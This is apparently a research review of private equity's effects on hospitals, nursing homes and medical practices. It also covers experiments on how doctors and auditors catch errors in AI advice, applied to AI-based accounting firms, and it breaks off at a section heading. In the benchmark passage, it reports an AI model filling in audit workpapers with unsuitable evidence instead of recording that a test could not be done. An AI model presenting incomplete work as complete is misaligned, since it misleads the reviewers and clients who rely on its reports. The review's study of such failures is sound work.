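Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023), in *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes*, compared 51 hospitals that private equity firms bought between 2010 and 2017 with 259 similar hospitals that the firms did not buy. The researchers used difference-in-differences on 4.8 million Medicare stays from up to three years before and after each deal. They counted hospital-acquired conditions, which are harms that arise during a hospital stay and that Medicare considers preventable, such as a fall or an object left inside the body after surgery.

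These conditions rose by 4.6 per 10,000 stays, or 25%, relative to the comparison hospitals. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, was 2.0 to 7.2. Falls rose by 27%. Bloodstream infections from central lines, tubes placed in a large vein, rose by 38%, even though the hospitals placed 16% fewer lines. Infections after surgery doubled from 10.8 to 21.6 per 10,000, but the study covered so few of the relevant operations that the increase could be due to chance.

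The in-hospital death rate, by contrast, fell by 0.2 percentage points relative to the comparison group. By 30 days after discharge, the difference was no longer clear. The acquired hospitals treated slightly younger patients and transferred more of them elsewhere, and a death after a transfer is not counted at the first hospital. A researcher who looked only at in-hospital deaths might have concluded that care had improved.

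Better record-keeping by the new owners probably doesn't explain the extra infections and falls. Medicare pays less to hospitals that perform badly on these conditions, so owners seeking more revenue have a reason to record fewer of them. But investors don't choose hospitals at random, and Kannan and colleagues caution that their results do not prove the acquisitions caused the harm.

Sneha Kannan also led the most useful recent study, published in the Annals of Internal Medicine in September 2025, which measured both staffing and deaths in the same hospitals. It compared 49 acquired hospitals with 293 others, using more than seven million emergency visits, according to HealthDay's *Drop in Hospital Salaries, Staffing Reported After Private Equity Acquisitions* (2025). The acquired hospitals cut spending on emergency and intensive care staff by 16% to 18%. Deaths in their emergency departments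 rose by 13%, or seven per 10,000 visits, according to the American College of Emergency Physicians' *New Analyses Highlight Gaps and Emerging Risks of Health Care Consolidation*. Investors bought these hospitals in the same years as those in the 2023 study, so many are probably the same hospitals, and the two studies should not count as independent evidence.

In *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions*, Cerullo, Yang and colleagues (2022) found fewer deaths among heart attack patients after private equity bought American hospitals, and no difference for the other conditions they examined. Kannan and colleagues suspect that the acquired hospitals were admitting lower-risk patients.

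The German evidence is harder to dismiss this way. *Hospital acquisitions and 30-day mortality after acute myocardial infarction and stroke* (2026) found that deaths within 30 days of a heart attack fell by 1.24 percentage points (interval 0.44 to 2.04) over three years, from a baseline of 12.8%. The acquired hospitals became more likely to run a catheterisation laboratory, where doctors can reopen a blocked artery, and the results hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were. The estimate is for hospital acquisitions, not private equity deals in particular. Still, it illustrates the quality theory well, since a buyer may pay for equipment that a hospital could not afford alone.

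### Nursing homes

*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) covers 4.2 million Medicare patients who entered a for-profit nursing home for a short stay, usually to recover after hospital treatment. Private equity firms bought 1,674 such homes in 128 deals. The homes used for comparison also had owners who wanted a profit, as accounting partners do, so the results are more relevant to accounting than a comparison with charities would be.

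In a simple difference-in-differences comparison, the chance that a patient died during the stay or in the next 90 days rose by only 0.3 percentage points after the buyouts. But the homes then began admitting healthier patients, with fewer cases of dementia and depression, which could have hidden a larger effect.

The researchers used distance to deal with this. Most families choose a nursing home nearby, and half the patients went to one within 4.8 miles. For each patient, the researchers took the distance to the nearest home owned by private equity and subtracted the distance to the nearest other home. They then split the patients into two equal groups by this difference. In the group relatively close to private equity homes, 24% of patients went to one, compared with 4% in the other group. The two groups had almost the same ages and illnesses, presumably because few people decide where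 to live by who owns the local nursing home.

Suppose that deaths were 0.4 percentage points more common in the closer group. Distance sent an extra 20 in every 100 of those patients to a private equity home, so the extra deaths must have come from those 20. Their risk of death therefore rose by

0.4 / 0.20 = 2 percentage points

The full model also compares each home with itself before and after the buyout, and patients with others in the same region and year. The estimated increase in the death rate is 1.95 percentage points, or about 11% of the average rate of 18%. The standard error of 0.7 points implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 points.

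The method assumes that distance affects survival only through the choice of home. It would fail if investors bought homes in places where people's health was already getting worse. Adding data on local income, poverty and housing barely changed the estimate, and when the researchers reran the analysis as if the buyouts had happened three years earlier, they found almost no effect. But the estimate doubled to 4 points when they defined local areas more narrowly, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

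The harm was also uneven. Gupta and colleagues estimate that the patients least inclined to choose a private equity home would have done slightly better in one. They also cite an earlier study of five chains in Ohio that used a similar distance method and found little evidence of worse care, though it did not examine deaths.

### Medical practices

Physician practices resemble accounting firms more closely than hospitals do. *Association of Private Equity Acquisition of Physician Practices* (Singh, Song and colleagues, 2022) followed 578 dermatology, gastroenterology and ophthalmology practices that private equity firms bought between 2016 and 2020. It compared them with 2,874 matched independent practices, using private insurance claims from one year before each deal to two years after.

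| Measure | Change relative to independent practices | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Charge per claim | +20.2% | 13.1% to 27.3% |
| Amount allowed per claim | +11.0% | 5.6% to 16.5% |
| Patients seen | +25.8% | 15.8% to 35.6% |
| New patients | +37.9% | 25.6% to 50.2% |
| All visits and procedures | +16.3% | 1.0% to 32.0% |
| Share of established patients' visits billed as over 30 minutes | +9.4% | 1.7% to 17.0% |

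The charge is what the practice bills, and the allowed amount is closer to what it receives. Singh and colleagues included only physicians who worked at the same practice before and after the deal, so newly hired physicians probably don't explain the growth. If the physicians had worked the same hours without extra help, they would have had about 14% less time for each visit or procedure. Yet the practices billed a larger share of visits as long ones. The physicians may have worked longer hours or passed work to other staff, or the practices may have billed for more time than patients received.

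Researchers cannot determine this from the claims because nurse practitioners, who have less training than physicians, often bill under a supervising physician's name. The same problem arises when an accountant signs a tax return drafted by AI.

The claims also don't show whether care got better or worse. *Private Equity Acquisition of Gastroenterology Practices and Colonoscopy Price and Quality* (2025) found that prices rose by 4.5% and spending per physician by 16% after acquisitions, while colonoscopy quality did not improve. Patients paid more for about the same care, but this is not evidence that physicians were missing more during colonoscopies.

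In *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations*, Dixit, Philips and colleagues (2026) compared 24,397 Medicare patients whose primary care doctors joined private equity firms with 121,939 similar patients. Hospital admissions that good primary care can often prevent, such as those for poorly controlled diabetes, rose by 0.2%, with an interval from a fall of 4% to a rise of 5%, so a large increase is unlikely. Emergency visits fell by 1.4%, although this result did not hold in every version of the analysis.

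The study followed patients for only a year and a half after each deal, and harm may take longer to appear. *Study Shows Patient Care Experience Worsened After Private Equity Acquisition of Hospitals* (2025), from the Boston medical centre BIDMC, reports that patients' ratings of acquired hospitals fell further behind those of other hospitals with each additional year.

### Whether harm follows staffing cuts

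The 2023 study of infections and falls did not measure staffing, and Kannan and colleagues offer staff cuts only as one possible explanation. In the 2025 study, which did measure staffing, emergency departments lost staff and had more deaths. Intensive care units also lost staff, but their death rates did not change significantly, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds*. Both departments transferred more patients, especially sicker ones, which may have kept some deaths out of the intensive care figures.

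Not all hospital studies find lasting cuts to clinical staff. *Private Equity in the Hospital Industry* (Gao, Sevilir and Kim, 2023) reports that the number of core medical workers fell after acquisitions but later returned to its earlier level, while cuts to administrative jobs lasted. A hospital-wide count could hide a cut in the emergency department, so this finding may be compatible with evidence of cuts there.

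Cuts do not necessarily deepen with each sale, either. *Financial Health After Private Equity Hospitals Are Sold* (2025) looked at 36 hospitals sold by their first private equity owners. Those bought by a second private equity firm raised their spending compared with those bought by others. The sample is small, and some of the extra money may have gone on rent or administration. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that an accounting firm such as Citrin Cooperman, now with its second private equity owner, must be making deeper cuts.

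Nursing homes offer the most detailed evidence. After a buyout, the nursing assistants and licensed practical nurses who do most of the bedside care spent about five minutes less per patient each day, a cut of nearly 3%, while registered nurses, who have the most training, spent over two minutes more. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the owners may have shifted towards more qualified staff to maintain quality, or because regulators watch the number of registered nurses closely. If regulators were the reason, an investor-owned accounting firm might similarly keep every partner whose signature the law requires and cut the hours of the staff below them, which no regulator counts.

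The staff cuts explain little of the rise in deaths. Using an earlier estimate of how nursing hours affect mortality, Gupta and colleagues calculate that the cuts would raise the death rate by about 0.25 percentage points, an eighth of the increase they found. The rest must have other causes, unless the earlier estimate is too low. The homes kept some patients longer, and Medicare pays in full for only the first 20 days. Interest and rent also took money that could have paid for care. The homes' interest payments more than tripled, because private equity firms usually put the purchase debt on the company they buy, and many homes began paying rent on buildings they had once owned.

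None of these studies shows what happens to patients when less-trained staff replace physicians. Dixit and colleagues cite research on staff turnover and workforce changes after acquisitions, but they could not separate nurse practitioners' work from physicians' in their own data. This gap matters here because a physician supervising several nurse practitioners is perhaps the closest thing in medicine to an accountant reviewing AI drafts.

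### What carries over to accounting and law

Physician practices are the best guide to accounting because investors build groups of medical practices and groups of accounting firms in much the same way. After investors bought physician practices, prices and volume rose, and researchers have found no clear short-term harm. Accounting looks similar so far. Fees for benefit-plan audits rose, and nobody knows whether errors became more or less common.

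The results from hospitals and nursing homes are more worrying, but they are a weaker guide. They do show that inspections and licences may not prevent harm. Medicare recorded the infections and charged hospitals for poor results, but the infections still rose. Owners of accounting and law firms have less reason to protect quality, because mistakes there take longer to appear and nobody counts them. A lawyer's mistake about a property boundary may surface only when the buyer sells the house ten years later.

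Researchers would also need a lot of data to detect harm. The conditions that Kannan and colleagues studied rose from about 18 to 23 per 10,000 stays, and a simple comparison would need about 150,000 stays in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. Borysoff and colleagues expected to have 361 client-years after the accounting deals, so the absence of proven harm in accounting is very little evidence that the deals are harmless.

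Client selection would be another obstacle. *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health* (Jiao, 2025) found that acquired hospitals' share of births covered by Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, fell by 12%. An accounting group that dropped clients with messy records would file fewer faulty returns even if it checked them no more carefully. Researchers could not easily correct for this using clients' distance from the firm, because clients who upload their papers don't need an accountant nearby.

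AI roll-ups differ most from these investor-owned providers in the work they cut. A nursing assistant helps patients to the toilet and keeps wounds clean, and when she leaves, nothing replaces her. Zirui Song, a co-author of both hospital studies, told Harvard Medical School that in emergency and intensive care, cutting staff "often means cutting the capacity to take care of people". An AI roll-up replaces the junior preparer with software, which may make fewer mistakes than she did, though busier reviewers may catch a smaller share of them.

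The comparison with medicine would therefore fail if the drafts improved enough to make up for weaker review, or if debt caused most of the harm in nursing homes. Quality-of-care ratings fell most in homes with heavy debts, and fell only in homes that relied more than average on Medicare, which pays the same daily rate regardless of quality. An accounting group that borrowed little would avoid the pressure of debt. Its tax clients pay their own bills and can leave if the work gets worse, which should discourage the group from letting quality fall, but only if clients can tell. Audits are more like nursing home care, because the lender who relies on the audit opinion neither chooses the auditor nor pays the fee.

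The comparison could also make AI roll-ups look safer than they are. The extra falls and infections happened to one patient at a time, and ward staff could see them. A faulty software update could put the same mistake into thousands of tax returns in a week, and the hospital and nursing home data don't show how often that would happen or how long it would go unnoticed.

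## Experiments on professionals who check AI output, and studies of their skills

When software does a junior preparer's work, clients depend on a qualified reviewer to catch its mistakes. Researchers have studied how well reviewers do this mostly with doctors, by planting mistakes in AI advice and counting how many the doctors accept. These experiments don't test the effects of ownership, and none put participants under pressure from an owner to finish sooner.

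### Radiologists and planted errors

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each mammogram and presented it as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

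| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when their own knowledge or other evidence should lead them to reject it. Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. That group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

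The last column is roughly a catch rate. In the invented tax group, reviewers had to catch a third of the errors in AI drafts to keep clients from being worse off than before, and only the most experienced radiologists reached that rate. The column may slightly understate the catch rate, because a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and then choose another wrong rating.

The exact figures probably don't carry over to everyday work. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real tools, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. Radiologists might take more care with a real patient, but rarer errors would give them less reason to check. The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions, so it doesn't show how many of the 12 mammograms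 the radiologists would have rated correctly on their own.

A smaller eye-tracking study did make that comparison. Ten readers from the British breast screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that the readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time. They seem to have taken the absence of a mark to mean that nothing was there. An accountant may react the same way to a tax return in which the software has flagged nothing, which is what happens when a bank form is missing.

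False alarms also misled readers, at least the inexperienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans on which the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. The inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 such scans unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 with it. The very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times.

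Reviewers may be just as easy to mislead when the bad advice comes from a person. Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers gave doctors the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced the doctors' accuracy by about the same amount in both cases. An accountant who approves a junior's wrong draft makes a similar mistake, so the results for AI don't by themselves show that reviewing juniors' work was safer. However, the junior could answer questions about the file.

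### Doctors with advice from language models

Radiology software usually marks a spot on an image, while language models answer in fluent prose, which is closer to the memos and draft returns an accountant receives.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a model from 2024. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

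Doctors who received only unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 8 to 20. The second group received sound advice on three of its six cases. If the flawed advice did not lower scores on those three, scores on the other three were about 28 points lower. No group worked without advice, so part of this gap reflects the help that the first group got from good advice.

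*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) can better separate the AI's help from its harm because physicians answered before seeing its output. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 questions. After each answer, they saw the answer and sources given by an AI system built on Llama-4 Scout, a freely downloadable model from 2025, and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

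On average, then, the AI did much more good than harm. But the people who rely on a review need it most when the reviewer is right and the AI is wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 cases where that happened, or 65%. They kept it in only 8 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one cited source supported the AI's wrong answer, compared with 23 of the 25 where they thought none did. Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, so this difference could partly be because physicians who already doubted themselves read the sources more generously.

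This is relevant to the source links in Current's Tax AI. An accountant can use a link to a wage statement to confirm what the client earned. A link to a tax rule is less conclusive, because the rule may appear to allow a deduction it forbids, and a busy accountant may see the link and move on.

The format of the advice also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, a model from 2023. The first kind gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation, the second listed five possible diagnoses, and the third included a step-by-step explanation. Radiologists with step-by-step explanations were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI (interval 5.3 to 19.2). The other two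 formats brought no clear gain. The list did particularly badly when its first suggestion was wrong, because radiologists adopted that suggestion in 63% to 80% of cases.

Spitzer and colleagues' figures give only weak support for their conclusion that explanations help physicians find and correct the AI's mistakes. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time when it came with almost no reasoning. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step. In cases where its answers were equally good or bad in every format, the explanations made no significant difference. The simplest reading is that doctors gained because they got better advice and accepted more of it.

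AI sometimes does better alone than with a doctor, which is a harder finding for defenders of review. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors consulted an AI either before or after forming their own opinion. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources, but doctors and AI together did not automatically do better than the AI alone.

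An owner could cite these trials as grounds for cutting review, since reviewers evidently reject some good advice, and the argument has some merit for routine work. But the researchers had already gathered the relevant facts and written them into the cases, whereas an accountant often has to notice that a fact is missing. Average scores also count all mistakes equally, so a reviewer who makes ten good answers slightly worse and stops one ruinous mistake lowers the average, even though her work is worth paying for.

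### Auditors who discount AI evidence

Experiments on auditors have mostly found the opposite mistake, giving AI too little weight. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) gave auditors evidence that contradicted a client's estimate. Auditors who believed the evidence came from their firm's AI system proposed smaller corrections to the client's figures than those who believed it came from a human specialist, especially when the client had based its estimate on fairly objective inputs.

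Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026), in *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, offer one explanation. In their experiments, a client's managers had chosen an aggressive discount rate, the rate that converts future income into its value today, and a valuation specialist advised the auditors that it was aggressive. The advice and the specialist's qualifications were the same for every auditor, but some learned that the specialist had relied heavily on AI and others that the specialist had relied on it less.

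Before they saw the case, the auditors wrote about either their strongest or their weakest professional skill. Many chose data analytics or IT as their weakest. Auditors who had written about a weakness gave less weight to the AI-heavy advice, thought less of the specialist and accepted more of the client's optimism. Those who had written about a strength did not. According to Moone (2026) in *Study*, an article from the researchers' business school, the researchers recruited highly experienced auditors through several major Dutch firms and had them work on paper, in person. A second experiment added a group who wrote about their commute. Auditors who had written about a strength relied on the AI-heavy advice more than this group did.

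The doctors' and the auditors' results may have a common cause, which is that people tend to choose the easier option. In the audit experiments, accepting the AI's evidence means telling a client that its figures are wrong, so distrust of AI gives an auditor a convenient reason to avoid an argument. For a reviewer checking an AI-drafted tax return, accepting the draft takes less work than rejecting it. If this explanation is right, a roll-up's accountants will accept too many faulty drafts and its auditors will ignore too many good warnings. No experiment has tested it directly.

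Writing about one's strengths would also be a risky remedy to adopt widely. The exercise made auditors rely more on AI advice, but the advice in these experiments was always sound, so nobody knows whether it would also make them accept bad advice. Later work by Commerford and Jenny Ulla found that users' reliance on an algorithm also depended partly on how their firm described the algorithm's ability to adapt, according to Gies Business (2025). In an AI roll-up, the owner that writes this description may also own the software.

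No published study seems to have adapted the mammography experiment to accounting by planting errors in AI-drafted tax returns or audit files and counting how many the accountants caught. The closest attempt may be *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?* by Holmstrom and Peters, who plan two experiments. They predict that automating part of the work will make auditors less motivated and worsen their judgment on the next task, but they have no results yet.

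There is better evidence on the errors that reviewers would face. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven AI models on 45 workpapers for six invented companies. Workpapers are the spreadsheets in which auditors record their tests and conclusions. Licensed auditors helped write the answers and the marking scheme, which covered about ten points per workpaper. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got 96% of the points right, but only 69% of its workpapers were right on every point. If reviewers caught three quarters of the faulty workpapers, about 8 in every 100 finished workpapers would still contain an error.

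Some of the errors would be hard to see because the workpaper would still look complete to a hurried reviewer. The AI sometimes checked customers' payments against a report from the client when it should have used a bank statement. When the evidence for a test was missing, it sometimes filled in the workpaper with whatever it had instead of recording that it could not do the test. It also wrote at length about how it had reached an answer and less clearly about what the evidence showed, which slows review.

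Consistency was also a problem. Claude Opus 5.5 passed all eight attempts on only 44% of the tasks, so a reviewer who has seen it do a test correctly three times can't assume it will do so a fourth time. The models took a median of seven to twelve minutes, while auditors estimated that the same work would take them two to twelve hours. Huang and colleagues did not score junior auditors, who might have made as many mistakes, on the tasks.

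These models are much newer than those in the medical trials, and models are improving quickly, so reviewers will see fewer errors than the doctors did. But the planted-error experiments measure whether people catch the errors that remain, and better software does not obviously make people more alert to them.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Swedish radiologists have shown that AI can replace much of the human checking in breast screening without missing more cancers. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the dates as April 2021 to December 2022. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two read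 those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
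| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, from two readings per woman to little more than one. They found 29% more cancers (interval 9% to 51%) and did not raise more false alarms.

Cancers that appear between screenings matter most for judging the safety of the change. Some grew quickly after a clear mammogram, but others were already visible and the readers missed them. Few fields have such a good measure of the errors that get past review. The trial showed what the researchers had set out to show, that AI-supported reading was not worse by more than a margin they had fixed beforehand. It did not establish the 12% cut in these cancers that AusDoc's headline credits to AI. About 82 women had such cancers with AI, against 93 without, and the interval around the 12% figure runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, according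 to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026).

The cancers that appeared between screenings also tended to be less dangerous in the AI group, where 75 were invasive and 38 were larger or more advanced, compared with 89 and 48 in the other group. These are counts without formal statistical tests. Sánchez notes that nobody has measured the effect on deaths or on overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Some of the additional cancers found in the AI group may be of this kind.

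MASAI is consistent with the experiments with planted errors. Suppose 100 women with cancer are screened, and a radiologist working alone would find 74 of the cancers. The AI marks 85, and she confirms 78 of those. She finds only 4 of the 15 it misses, half as many as she would have found without it, but her total still rises from 74 to 82. The benefit depends on the AI missing few cancers, which is why results are so much worse in an experiment that makes it wrong 30% of the time.

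Several features of the trial made this possible. The radiologists only had to decide whether a woman needed further tests. They used a commercial system that researchers had already tried on past mammograms, Transpara 1.7.0 (version identified in Hall (2026), *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). The AI's score directed the second radiologist to the women most likely to have cancer. Researchers also checked after the first 80,000 women that detection had not fallen, and then followed the women long enough to count the cancers that screening had missed.

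An accounting group would find most of this difficult to copy. It handles many kinds of questions, and engineers keep changing a system like Tax AI in response to corrections, so results from testing the January version may not hold for the March version. Almost nobody follows up on tax returns to find out which were wrong. In MASAI, a radiologist still read every mammogram, and the AI replaced much of the second reading. Most tax returns never had a second reading. A firm that followed the Swedish model would keep one careful reviewer for every return and add another for the riskiest tenth, which is more review than most small practices do now.

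### Whether reviewers lose skill

AI also helps doctors find adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies. Sánchez describes a randomized trial of 685 patients in which doctors found an adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they didn't. A Polish study raised the possibility that doctors who get used to this help do worse when it is switched off.

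In a study published in August 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four centres that had recently introduced it. In the three months before AI came into routine use, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). That drop would mean that about 39 of the 648 patients had an adenoma that the same doctors missed but would have found before AI was introduced.

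This was an observational study that did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so the doctors or their patients may have changed for other reasons. If the centres tended to use AI for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, the patients who had ordinary colonoscopies would have had fewer adenomas to find. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for every factor that might explain it.

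Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested another explanation for the doctors' apparent loss of skill through Science Media Centre Spain (2025). The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been busier rather than less skilled. This would still concern clients of an AI roll-up, where owners also expect staff to use the time saved to handle more files. If Osmani is right, a caseload limit would help more than retraining.

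Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over years. Budzyń and colleagues wrote of "a negative effect on endoscopist behaviour", as quoted by HMP Global Learning Network. The doctors may have looked less carefully because they were used to waiting for the software to mark something. A lapse in attention might be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge, but the study didn't follow the doctors long enough to find out. Sánchez searched for direct evidence of lost skill among doctors and found only this study, so it is more a reason to measure the effect elsewhere than a basis for policy.

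### Juniors who no longer write the first draft

Experienced reviewers at least learned the work before AI took it over. A partner who notices that a landlord has claimed no insurance usually does so because she once typed up hundreds of landlords' expenses herself. If software now enters the expenses, the accountants who review returns in 2035 may never have prepared one from receipts.

The best indirect evidence comes from trainee radiologists. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* compares early-stage trainees with advanced trainees who had completed a dedicated period in breast imaging. On cancerous cases, wrong AI output nearly halved the early-stage trainees' accuracy, while the advanced trainees did about as well with wrong output as with correct output. Even when the AI was right, the early-stage trainees rated only 44% of cancerous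 cases correctly, so many of them did not yet know enough to judge its advice. The advanced trainees also had more general experience, so the comparison can't show how much of their resistance to wrong output came from their time in breast imaging.

The tools may also interfere with learning. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research on office work in which people with fluent AI help felt they understood the material well but learned the least. In accounting, the equivalent would be a junior who can explain a return convincingly but would not have known how to prepare it.

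Other results are more encouraging. CPA Practice Advisor's *Auditors Once Feared AI Would Take Their Jobs* describes an experiment in which novice auditors with generative AI identified more relevant fraud risks than experienced auditors without it. Experienced auditors with AI did best. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. But these studies measured how well beginners perform with AI, and a firm's beginners could excel with its help yet never become good reviewers.

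No study appears to have followed junior accountants or lawyers who skipped writing first drafts through to the reviews they later carried out. Professional bodies are still worried. A year-long study of one British firm, published by ICAS (2026), the Scottish institute of chartered accountants, calls for steps to keep AI from widening skills gaps. Fieldguide, which sells AI software to auditors, reports that audit committee chairs have heard a similar warning that new auditors may struggle to learn how to challenge AI.

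*Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?* used a large set of employee résumés to track firms' AI staff. Similar data could give a rough idea of whether firms with more AI still promote their own juniors to review work or hire reviewers from elsewhere. Résumés would not show how well those people review, so researchers would also have to test accountants who trained before and after their firms adopted AI on the same files with planted errors.

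Private equity ownership could make the problem worse. Training a junior costs money now and produces a good reviewer in perhaps seven years, by which time most private equity funds will have sold the firm. A buyer might pay less for a group with weak juniors, but would have trouble spotting the weakness. Current, which says it will never sell, has more reason to pay for training. A large group can also train people outside client work. Deloitte's audits improved after it opened a training centre, which suggests that this can help. Juniors could prepare a sample of old returns by hand and compare their work with the AI's drafts.

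### Ways to raise the catch rate

Having a second person check the riskiest cases has by far the best evidence, because MASAI tested it on real patients and counted the missed cancers. Evidence for other measures comes from smaller experiments or doesn't exist.

One common proposal is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance, citing a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, who recruited members of the public rather than professionals. Chanda and colleagues had every physician answer first, so we can't tell from their results whether it helped. The Everett trial compared the two orders among doctors and found that both improved diagnosis, but higher overall scores don't necessarily mean that the doctors caught more of the AI's errors.

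Working out an answer before seeing the AI's also takes up the time that AI is supposed to save. An accountant who had to complete each return before opening the AI's draft would have no use for the draft. The method makes more sense for the few large judgments in a file. An auditor could write down what share of customers' debts she expects to go unpaid before reading the AI's memo on them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a broadly similar procedure for accountants, but warns that compulsory checks can become a formality and can make people cling to a mistaken first opinion. It does not assume that results from other settings will hold in accounting.

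Explaining an AI's output does not always help people check it. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the harm. *Trusting the Tool* suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance if checking the answer is much easier than working it out, but can otherwise increase it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, similarly reports that people defer to AI more as its output gets harder to check. A firm would therefore do better to make checking easy, for instance by showing the receipt beside the figure, than to have the AI give longer explanations.

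Dratsch suggested showing users how confident the AI is, but his experiment didn't test this. A language model's probabilities may mislead users, since the probability it assigns to its next word is not the probability that an accounting treatment is right. A roll-up could instead show how often accountants have corrected the same field. That rate would understate the errors in fields where accountants had missed some, but it would direct attention to fields with known problems.

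Doctors in the Pakistani trial still followed planted errors after 20 hours of training, but every participant had taken the course, so untrained doctors might have done even worse. AI can also do some of the reviewing. When Huang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to find and correct errors in completed workpapers, the share that passed every check rose from 29% to 62%. However, the models' reviews made some individual workpapers worse.

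Two of the most promising measures for accounting remain untested there. Researchers plant errors to measure catch rates, but nobody seems to have tried planting them routinely to keep accountants alert, as airports do by projecting images of weapons onto scans of real luggage. No experiment has tested caseload limits either, even though there is a federal limit on Pap smears and heavier workloads are suspected of causing the Polish result. Sánchez also proposes regular tests of how well people work without AI and records of how often they overrule it, but says both still need validation.

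An AI roll-up could test planted errors and caseload limits together in one tax season. It would randomly assign reviewers to 20 or 40 returns a week and put known mistakes into a small share of the drafts. Before filing, it would remove any planted mistakes the reviewers missed. The experiment would mainly require the reviewers' time.

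## What field data and audit inspections show about AI in accounting firms

In the experiments with planted errors, researchers knew which AI outputs were wrong. Researchers studying AI in working accounting firms don't have that information, so they mostly measure how fast accountants work and how many clients they serve. Audit inspectors look for mistakes, but they have seen little generative AI in the files they review. Hardly any of this evidence comes from investor-owned firms.

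### Choi and Xie's field study

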